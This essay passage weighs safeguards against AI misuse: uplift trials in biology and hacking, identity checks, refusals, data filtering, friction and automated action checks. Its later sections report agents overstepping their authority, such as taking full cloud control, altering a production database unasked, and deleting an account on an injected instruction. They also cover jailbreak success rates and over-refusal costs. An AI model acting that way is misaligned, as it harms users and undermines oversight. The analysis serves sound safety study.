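Making a biological weapon also requires somebody to handle living material. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial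 shows how hard the work itself is when the developers add no obstacles.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but its members grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

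So few people finished that the main comparison is nearly uninformative. The confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The low completion rates are still informative, because specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The work was a bigger obstacle than they expected, and AI did much less to remove it.

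Part of that obstacle seems to be manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a movement by watching it than by reading a description. But manual skill alone doesn't explain the differences between tasks. Experts had expected cell growing to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Success was much rarer in assembling DNA, where participants had to choose the right pieces and supplies and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Newer models may correct that advice even if users' manual skills don't improve.

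The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and picked their materials from a list, so they never had to buy anything or explain to a supplier why they wanted it. Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case with the best available systems. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and can tell when a model is wrong.

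Other laboratory evidence is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot and suggests that projects are likely to fail where AI, people and equipment have to work together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials and reports that this pilot found a trend in favour of AI but had five people in each group, too few to conclude much. Its list also shows that results can change quickly. A 2024 trial of Anthropic's Claude 3 found no significant uplift, while a later one found uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4.

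The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. It concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gave them material help. This conclusion should be treated with caution because the trial compared the two models with each other rather than with the internet, it had few participants and one extreme result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

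Hands-on work therefore remains a real obstacle for untrained people, though the evidence is more than a year old. It would be unwise to rely on that obstacle to stop someone with a biology degree.

### Hacking, where the person was the manual step

Computer attacks require no manual work, and for them the obstacle disappeared within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried hacking challenges, half of them with AI.

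Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest complete attack, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to succeed than novices without it, while the gap was 5 points for people with a technical background. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the AI users had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. Refusals therefore meant noticeable extra effort for about one AI user in five.

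RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents that were publicly available in April 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and that the full set cost less than $20 in fees. People in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The agents' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a program got stuck.

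The models had improved between the two studies, but the way people used them had changed too. With a chatbot, the user has to understand the advice, carry it out and report what happened, while an agent does all of that itself. The typing, misreading and giving up in the first trial were unplanned friction, which went away when the user no longer had to take part.

The second study had no group of novices, so it doesn't show that a random person would succeed. Installing the tool still puts some people off, although a chatbot can explain how to install it. Nobody was defending the practice systems, whereas real companies sometimes notice an intruder. Even so, the agents have become stronger since April. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have now solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute has built.

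### Faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks

Real attacks have changed much as these studies suggest they would. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers connect an AI model to software that security teams wrote to test their own defences. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses or attacks are new, but people can now carry out the attacks faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

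In one case Johnson describes, an attacker gave an agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, without saying where to look or how. The agent succeeded after 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company follows dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI.

It may sound reassuring that the attacks aren't novel, but cheap persistence can do a lot of damage by itself. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

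1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. A person would probably get bored long before the hundredth attempt. In the harm formula, *N* rises because each attempt takes little effort, and *d* falls because a failed attempt no longer discourages anyone.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, with each having its own chance of finding something. If an organisation has closed the weakness, the hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. The NCSC says that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency considers the attacks noisy and so easy to detect, although it warns that future tools may be quieter. An attacker can't avoid the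 target's own defences by switching to a different AI model, so those defences are harder to get round than a safeguard inside the model.

### Identity checks for the strongest models

AI companies have responded partly by asking who the user is. Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered its strongest model in two versions. It described the first pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas of Mythos for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic kept two versions for 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can also apply for advanced hacking abilities on some of its cheaper models.

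OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar scheme at the company, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can request access for a team.

An application takes some effort, but its main effect is to identify the applicant, so the company knows whom to cut off or report if something goes wrong. The check also burdens criminals more than security firms, which a longer form wouldn't do, because a security firm already has an address, customers and a history, while a criminal has to invent them or use somebody else's. A criminal could also steal an approved employee's login, and the opportunities to do so grow with the number of approved organisations. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was adding roughly 150 organisations in the middle of the year to its programme for defenders. There seems to be no public evidence on how many attackers such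 checks turn away.

Restrictions meant to stop misuse can also hinder legitimate researchers. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) reports that biosafety restrictions limited which Anthropic models its researchers could test on routine searches of virus databases.

A company can also give people a powerful model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code for weaknesses and suggest repairs. A customer who sees only a list of faults in a particular program can't redirect the model to attack a hospital. They could still misuse the list if the program belongs to somebody else, so it still matters who the customers are.

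### Refusals and paywalls

Everyone else faces the ordinary safeguards, which block dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

Seven hours of work would discourage most opportunists, but a determined actor might accept it, and others can reuse the result until the company repairs the weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who can make ten attempts with specially written inputs get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would need only a 7% chance of success to produce that result.

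Refusals are therefore much more effective when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker. Suppose a company closes an account after three failed attempts. At a 7% chance of success per attempt, an attacker succeeds with about one account in five, and so needs five accounts on average instead of one. As with usage caps, how much this helps depends on the price of a new account.

A subscription fee is a cruder barrier because it blocks people who won't pay, whatever they want to do. In January 2026, X limited image generation on its social network to paying subscribers. Users had been making enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of real women with Grok, the site's built-in AI tool. According to The New York Times (2026), the restriction significantly reduced the number of images.

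The idea of a trivial inconvenience would predict this. Many people who made these pictures were amusing themselves, and they stopped when they had to pay and give X their payment details. But the count covered only pictures on X, and Grok's separate app still let people make images without paying. Nobody seems to have measured how many people moved there, so the fall in images on X overstates the fall in harm by an unknown amount.

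Anyone willing to pay the fee could also still use the tool, including people determined to humiliate a particular woman. Later that month X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by removing it from the training text, rather than relying on the model to refuse to share it. Unlike an identity check, the resulting gap in what the model has learned remains when someone copies the model to their own computer.

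Bengio and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of training data looks promising against complex harms such as weapons development, and less so against simple ones such as offensive text. That makes sense, since a model needs many specific facts to help build a weapon and hardly any to write something offensive. But developers can't be sure they have found all the dangerous material in such a large collection of text, and some dangerous knowledge is also useful, such as the programming skills that let a model both repair software and break into it.

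The Chinese company Moonshot has tried to make its AI model less capable of hacking. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous version's 33%.

Whether that is a large effect depends on the comparison. The model now fails 19% of the test's tasks instead of 9.5%, or about twice as many. But the removal eliminated only 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model had gained over its predecessor, about a sixth. An attacker who switches from the old version to the new one still gets a far better tool. Most of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product.

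Someone could also try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. That takes skill, data and computing power, which adds friction, at least for the first person to do it. Bengio and colleagues note that making a model "unlearn" something after training has proved easy to reverse, and that filtering the data beforehand seems harder to undo. An agent that can search the web may be able to look up some of what it never learned, in which case missing facts would limit it less than missing practised skills.

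### Open-weight models and resold accounts

Identity checks, refusals and account closures work only if the attacker uses the developer's own service. The NCSC's officials said that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (an API is the connection through which other programs use a model). Both are ways to avoid those controls.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. The CrowdStrike analyst quoted by Johnson said that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that many attackers have got past them just by trying again. Johnson adds that even easily accessible open models can become powerful hacking tools in the right hands if good software guides them. The RAND result also suggests that an attacker doesn't need the best model, since a publicly available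 model from April 2026 could solve challenges that had defeated nearly everyone a few months earlier.

A reseller holds accounts with an AI company and passes on requests from strangers for a fee. Even if the company has verified the account holder perfectly, it does not learn who is making the requests. Resellers can offer newer models than an attacker could run at home, although the models' own refusals still apply. Using a reseller also carries some risk of exposure that running a model at home avoids, since the attacker has to pay somebody who may keep records or be working with the police.

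The earlier harm formula assumed that a substitute does as much harm as the original. A weaker model may do less. Let *r* be the harm done with the substitute as a share of the harm done with the restricted model. Among people who give up on the restricted one, the share of harm averted is then

1 − *s* × *r*

Suppose that 80% of them switch, the value assumed for determined actors in the worked example:

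| Harm done with the substitute, *r* | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 84% |

Restricting a model averts the most harm while it is well ahead of other models. If the best open-weight model is half as useful to an attacker when the restriction begins and 90% as useful a year later, the share averted falls from 60% to 28%, even if attackers behave the same way and find no new workarounds. Access restrictions on the strongest models are therefore best understood as a worldwide delay, and their value depends on how people use the time. Anthropic's scheme gives defenders the model first, and its $35 million fund for repairing open-source software could make that head start more useful. When attackers get an equally strong model, they won't be able to exploit the weaknesses that have already been repaired.

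That argument works for software because people can repair it. It is weaker for biology because the human body can't be updated in the same way. A year's delay there mostly gives people time to develop vaccines, tests and better checks on suppliers.

### Forms and tests that an agent can complete

Many safeguards outside AI companies depend on a person having to spend time on them. Examples include forms, essay questions, puzzles meant to keep out bots, and short courses that end with a test. An AI agent can now do much of this work for its user.

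If an application takes a person 40 minutes, completing 1,000 of them at $20 an hour would take 667 hours and cost more than $13,000. If an agent can complete each one for 20 cents, the total is $200. The 20 cents is an assumption, but RAND's agents finished an entire set of hacking challenges for less than $20. An honest applicant who fills in the form by hand still loses 40 minutes, so the step can burden honest applicants more than the people it is meant to deter.

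Longer forms don't solve this, because an AI agent can fill them out with little extra effort from the user. Harder questions don't solve it either. A supplier might check that a customer is a biologist by asking something only a biologist would know, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests. The quiz would turn away some real biologists and let in people who had asked a model.

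A waiting period works better, since an AI agent can't shorten it. But someone who plans ahead can have the agent start a hundred applications at once and come back when the wait is over, so the delay adds very little time per application.

A safeguard against deliberate misuse is therefore weak if it relies on effort that a machine can supply. The steps most likely to keep working are those that require an agent, however capable, to get something from another person or from the physical world.

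### Steps that still need a person

Physical goods are the clearest case. An agent can write an order, but somebody has to make the item, ship it and receive it at an address. A supplier can check the customer before shipping and refuse the order. Many of Hong and colleagues' participants failed even though the laboratory had already provided the materials and equipment, so controlling access to these adds to the difficulty the study measured.

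Suppliers would need to apply the same checks to contract laboratories and to automated laboratories that take orders by computer. Otherwise a customer could pay for the skilled work along with the materials. The limits on cold medicine showed that such checks also need records that sellers share, and that they work poorly when a neighbouring place has no rule.

Showing up in person with an identity document is harder to delegate than uploading a photograph of one. Requiring it makes creating accounts in bulk more expensive, although it doesn't reveal what someone intends, and people can pay others to go in their place. The operation that used about 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts would have paid $120,000 for them at $5 each. If each account required a different person to appear at a counter, and each charged $100, the cost would be $2.4 million. The organisers would also have 24,000 accomplices,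 any of whom could expose the operation.

For someone who needs only one account, the same check adds an hour of work and a record of their name. The record may matter more than the work, because an attacker who expects an investigation can't delegate the punishment to an AI agent.

Requiring a second person's approval is useful where an organisation controls the thing at risk, such as a payment, a customer database or a store of dangerous materials. An employee who wants to steal data can get an AI agent to do all the technical work, but still needs a colleague with a separate login to approve the request. The colleague needs the authority to say no, and requests have to be rare enough that approving them doesn't become a habit.

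The approval also has to go through a channel that the agent can't use. A message that appears to come from the finance director is weak evidence when AI can write personalised emails for a few cents. The second person should log in on their own device and look at the payment itself, or ring a number they already had.

The supplier, the bank or the organisation under attack takes all three steps, and they work whichever AI model the attacker uses. An attacker with an open-weight model still needs a delivery address and a way past the second signature. The steps protect much less against harm that consists only of words or pictures, because a man can make a sexualised image of a classmate on his own computer without a parcel, an identity document or anyone's approval.

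## Who bears the burden, and when a ban or an automated check works better

An identity check or a second signature can stop some attackers, but honest users must complete it too. Economists have studied a similar problem in welfare programmes, where governments want to help people in need without paying those who only pretend to need help. Their theory specifies when an obstacle turns away the people it is meant to stop, and it gives reason to worry that some AI safeguards turn away honest users instead.

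### Ordeals as a way of sorting people

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that does nobody any good in itself. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in healthcare. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. If applying lowers wellbeing by 11 units, the first person still comes out 89 ahead and the second has no reason to apply, so the government doesn't have to know which of them would gain more.

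A restriction can even leave the intended recipient better off. In an example by Nichols and Zeckhauser, one person earns twice as much per hour as another, and the government can see their incomes but not their hourly pay. If it offers too much to people with low incomes, the better-paid person will work less to qualify. When the low earner can work as much as they like, the government can pay at most 1.25 units before the better-paid person does this. If it pays only people who earn somewhat less than the low earner would choose to, qualifying becomes less attractive to the better-paid person. The payment can then rise to 1.575, which more than makes up for the low earner's lost earnings.

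This works only if the ordeal burdens impostors much more than the intended recipients. Let *v* be the value a person gains from the benefit and *c* the burden of the ordeal on them. People go through with the ordeal if *v* > *c*, so it sorts them well when those it is meant to help have a high *v* and a low *c*.

One of the paper's examples is a rule that public insurance pays for treatment only in a hospital. Most very ill people would choose the hospital anyway, so the rule puts little burden on them. But it applied to a little girl with a brain infection who preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had it waived for her. An ordeal that sorts people well on average still needs a way to make exceptions.

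### What happened when Social Security offices closed

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people with disabilities, and its local offices help them apply. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied 118 office closings by comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. The local offices don't make medical decisions, so a closing made it harder to apply without changing who qualified.

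After the closings, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The share of applicants who succeeded therefore fell by about 7% (0.84/0.90 = 0.93). It would have risen if the extra effort had mainly discouraged people with weak claims. The closings most affected people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The extra effort seems small. Waits at neighbouring offices grew by about five minutes, and processing took 3.4 days longer. The nearest open office was ten minutes farther by car, or 37 minutes by public transport. Deshpande and Li calculate that people would have to value their time at $100 an hour for lost time alone to explain why they gave up. That is probably far more than most of them could have earned, so lost time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

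An ordeal can also demand mental effort, and Deshpande and Li show that the theory can then give the opposite result. Standing in a queue costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings than a poor one, but a confusing form may be hardest for someone who is ill or had little schooling. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan distinguish the burdens of learning about a programme, complying with its rules, and coping with psychological effects such as stress and stigma. People with the least time, money or health often find all three hardest to bear.

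Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings' social costs were 5.4 times their benefits, a net loss of $1.2 billion, or about $10 million per office. This result depends on who should receive the money. If only the most severely disabled people deserve it, the closings did more good than harm. The study therefore shows that friction removed many people who qualified under the government's rules, but it does not show that friction removed the most severely disabled.

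Hassle has improved targeting elsewhere. Deshpande and Li describe an experiment in Indonesia where requiring households to apply for welfare in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mainly screened out richer households. In an American experiment, help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier and entitled to smaller benefits, so the hassle had been keeping out people with less need. But when the Indonesian programme moved its application sites farther away, fewer people applied and targeting did not improve. A modest obstacle may therefore be enough to improve targeting, and increasing it may only reduce the number of applicants.

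### Researchers who meet the same obstacles as attackers

Welfare programmes can use ordeals because the person who gains most from the benefit is usually the person who needs it most. With AI misuse, the person who gains most may be a criminal. If a criminal would gain 100 units from a powerful hacking model and a student who looks for faults in her spare time would gain 10, an ordeal with a burden of 11 units keeps out the student but not the criminal. The burden, *c*, may also be lower for the criminal, because an AI agent can fill in the forms.

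The burden probably differs among honest applicants too. A large security company has lawyers and administrators to handle an application. An independent researcher has to complete it alone, and may not have an employer or track record to list on it. The same goes for a biologist at a small university who needs a model to discuss viruses. There seems to be no published data on how many of these people give up.

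An AI company could test whether its paperwork keeps out qualified people by randomly offering some potential applicants help with it. If the offer brings in more applicants and the company approves them at the same rate as the rest, the paperwork was keeping out qualified people. The company should also check its own delays. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in disability applications after office closures to crowding at the remaining offices and only 4% to longer drives, so a slow review queue might discourage more people than a long form.

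Users can often turn off friction in a tool they already have. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about commands. The company's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands when prompted. If prompts are off in a quarter of sessions, the share of dangerous commands stopped falls to about 10%, and users who keep the prompts on still have to answer every one.

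### The case for deliberate friction

The legal scholars Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch think designers have removed too much friction from digital products. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), they propose laws that would put some back, for example by requiring a delay before a social media post appears or a question that tests whether users understand what they are agreeing to. They don't consider friction good in itself. They compare their proposals to laws that forbid megaphones at night or require a permit for a march, which restrict how people communicate but not what they say.

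American courts examine restrictions on the content of speech very strictly, but apply a more lenient test to neutral rules on time, place and manner, so some kinds of asymmetric friction are easier to defend than others. A law that delayed every message sent to more than 1,000 people at once might count as neutral, but one that delayed only messages about viruses probably wouldn't, because it would depend on the subject. Lawmakers may therefore find it easier to slow down mass actions than dangerous topics. These constitutional limits apply to governments, but not to the rules a private company makes for its own product.

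Friction can burden some people more than others even when everyone faces the same delay. Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* gives the example of a stock exchange that sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay is less than a thousandth of a second, which is too short for ordinary investors to notice, so it matters only to traders whose profits depend on being that fast.

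In *The case against efficiency*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that social media platforms often sacrifice deliberation and trust to keep people engaged. Frischmann extends the idea to AI in the interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, but he wants friction only in selected places. He points out that towns put speed bumps on residential streets, not on motorways, and that nobody wants one every five yards.

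These arguments are most convincing for harm that depends on speed or volume, such as rumours that spread before anyone can check them, but people find workarounds even there. *Fact and Friction*, a paper by legal and technical scholars, confirmed many of WhatsApp's claims about how its restrictions work but also found many ways to get round them. It still suggests that designs like WhatsApp's could serve as a model for legislation.

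### Three instruments compared

Friction leaves the final decision to the user, a ban leaves it to whoever made the rule, and an automated check leaves it to a program. Companies often combine the three. A chatbot can't refuse all help with weapons, for example, unless a program recognises which requests are about weapons.

| | Friction | Ban | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Helps if it makes people look at what they are doing | Prevents them, unless people then do the same thing by hand | Catches many, even when nobody is paying attention |
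| Impulses | A delay can give the impulse time to pass | Works unless there is an easy alternative | Can recognise a harmful act, but not a passing mood |
| Determined misuse | Weak if AI can supply the effort | Stronger, if it also covers the alternatives | Attackers can look for cases it misses |
| Cost to legitimate users | A little effort every time | They lose the option | Nothing for most, and a wrongly blocked action for a few |
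| Accountability | The person who went ahead | Whoever made the rule | The company that runs the check |
| Undoing a wrong block | The user can do it at once | Someone has to change the rule | The user needs an override or an appeal |

Anthropic tested its automated check on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using. An early version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. A wrong block is usually a minor problem, because the agent is told the reason and tries something else. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

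The check works in two stages. A fast first stage flags anything that looks suspicious. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews the flagged actions. Adding it reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but let more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. Reviewing each action carefully by hand could therefore be safer, and the company says that its check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It argues for automation on the grounds that most people don't review carefully.

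### Limiting what an agent has the power to do

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers rely too much on training agents to refuse. Refusal suits a chatbot, where the harm is in the text it produces. With an agent, the harm often depends on whether it has used more authority than the user gave it. If auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses, and *A* is the authority the user granted, the action should satisfy

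auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

A command that deletes a user account can be routine maintenance or a disaster, and nothing in its wording reveals which.

In one of the paper's tests, the material an agent was reading contained a hidden request to delete an account, presented as a demonstration. The original model refused, but a version with extra training against such attacks deleted the account 78% of the time, apparently because the request contained none of the words that version had learned to associate with danger. Models with the extra training also failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original.

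Li and Zhao would instead give each agent only the permissions its task requires and have a separate program check every action against them. They also explain why agents tend to take more permissions than they need. Narrow tools usually require more details, such as which folder or account to use, while powerful tools require few or none, so the easiest option is often the most dangerous. This asymmetric friction discourages the safer choice. Designers could reverse it by requiring an exact target and a reason before an agent can use a powerful tool.

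Anthropic reports that when one of its staff asked an agent to set up access for viewing billing records, the agent chose a role with full control over the company's cloud account. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

The same example counts against the paper's broader claim that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the model isn't given information about how much authority the user granted. Users often describe what they want in words, which a model can read. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks hidden in web pages and files succeeded against the newest Claude models 0.09% of the time with the automated check switched off. Training evidently provides some protection, though attacks tailored to these models might succeed more often than the ones tested, which were developed against an older model.

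There is a case for limiting an agent's permissions even if training helps, because an agent whose judgement fails can't misuse a permission it lacks. But it is hard to know which permissions to give. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem for tasks without a fixed plan, along with what should happen when one agent passes work to another.

### Deleting a production database

Whether to ban an agent from deleting data depends heavily on whether the database is a test copy or the production database, the live one that customers depend on. As an invented example, suppose a team has an agent delete test databases 1,000 times a year and production databases ten times a year, and that deleting either by hand takes five minutes.

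A ban on agents deleting test databases would take up 83 hours of the team's time a year. If 1% of the deletions were wrong and each mistake took an hour to repair, the ban would save at most ten hours. An automated check would work better because it would prevent most of those mistakes while wrongly blocking about four deletions.

For production databases, a ban would take only 50 minutes a year. If a wrong deletion took 500 hours to repair, the ban would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one every 600 years. If there is a 1% chance each year that an agent attempts such a deletion, and the automated check misses 17% of attempts, relying on the check alone would lose an expected 51 minutes a year, about the same as the ban. If attempts are more likely than that, the ban is better.

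Anthropic says that its agents have already tried to change the structure of a production database without permission. It also reports that, in another session, the automated check stopped an agent from shutting down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queuing deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of AI chips.

If the agent is banned from making the deletion, employees have to do it themselves, so retyping the database's name, keeping a recoverable copy and getting a colleague's approval are still useful. These steps would be a nuisance on a test database, but on the production database they add only a few minutes to a deletion that happens ten times a year.

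### A request for help with a dangerous pathogen

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, the harm lies in the answer, which the company can't take back once the user has read it, so Li and Zhao accept refusal in such cases. Critics who consider friction too weak for catastrophic acts are right about this step, because a delay or a retyped phrase would hardly matter to someone planning an attack.

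A ban on the most dangerous kinds of help is therefore easier to justify, but the program that applies it will make mistakes. Suppose the program performed as well as Anthropic's check does on commands, and one in a million requests about viruses was dangerous. The cautious first stage would refuse about 85,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one submitted. The full check would refuse about 4,000, but would be more likely to miss the dangerous one.

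The extra caution is worthwhile if

0.104 × *p* × *H* > 0.081 × (1 − *p*) × *k*

where *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *H* is the expected harm from answering one, and *k* is the cost of refusing a harmless one. The two decimals are the differences between the stages in dangerous requests missed and harmless requests blocked. If each wrong refusal costs $20 of somebody's time, *H* has to be more than about $16 million. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 led to an outbreak, the outbreak would have to cost more than $16 billion. COVID-19 cost trillions, so caution wins easily.

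But for a scientist developing a vaccine, a refusal could cost much more than $20. At $2,000 per refusal, the outbreak would have to cost $1.6 trillion to justify refusing, so the decision is much closer. This is the argument for giving verified laboratories a separate route. It takes the people with the highest *k* out of the calculation, so the company can be stricter with everyone else. The application has to be easy enough for small laboratories to complete, or they will bear most of the added strictness.

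People can get around a ban by switching models, which weakens it more here than for a company's own database. Honest researchers can switch too, though many will prefer to follow the rules.

### Who is to blame, and Europe's two-person rule

A manual step leaves a record of who went ahead, which can shift blame from a company to its users. Anthropic points out that permission prompts put the burden of review on users, who face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a company knows that people approve nearly everything, a prompt protects the company from blame more than it protects users from harm. It is fair to hold users responsible for an approval only if they had the time and information to refuse.

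The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of many high-risk systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely its overseer followed the instructions.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The organisation that wants to act does the extra work, and the person whom the system may have misidentified benefits. This is fairer than most of the cases above, where honest users do the extra work.

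A second reviewer helps only if they check each match themselves. If two reviewers each catch 60% of false matches independently, together they catch 84%, but if the second just agrees with the first, they still catch 60%. Two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about 25%. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. That keeps the cost down but makes it easier for one to defer to the other.

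The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the people with the most to lose may not get the second check.

The two-person rule doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act to postpone it. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).
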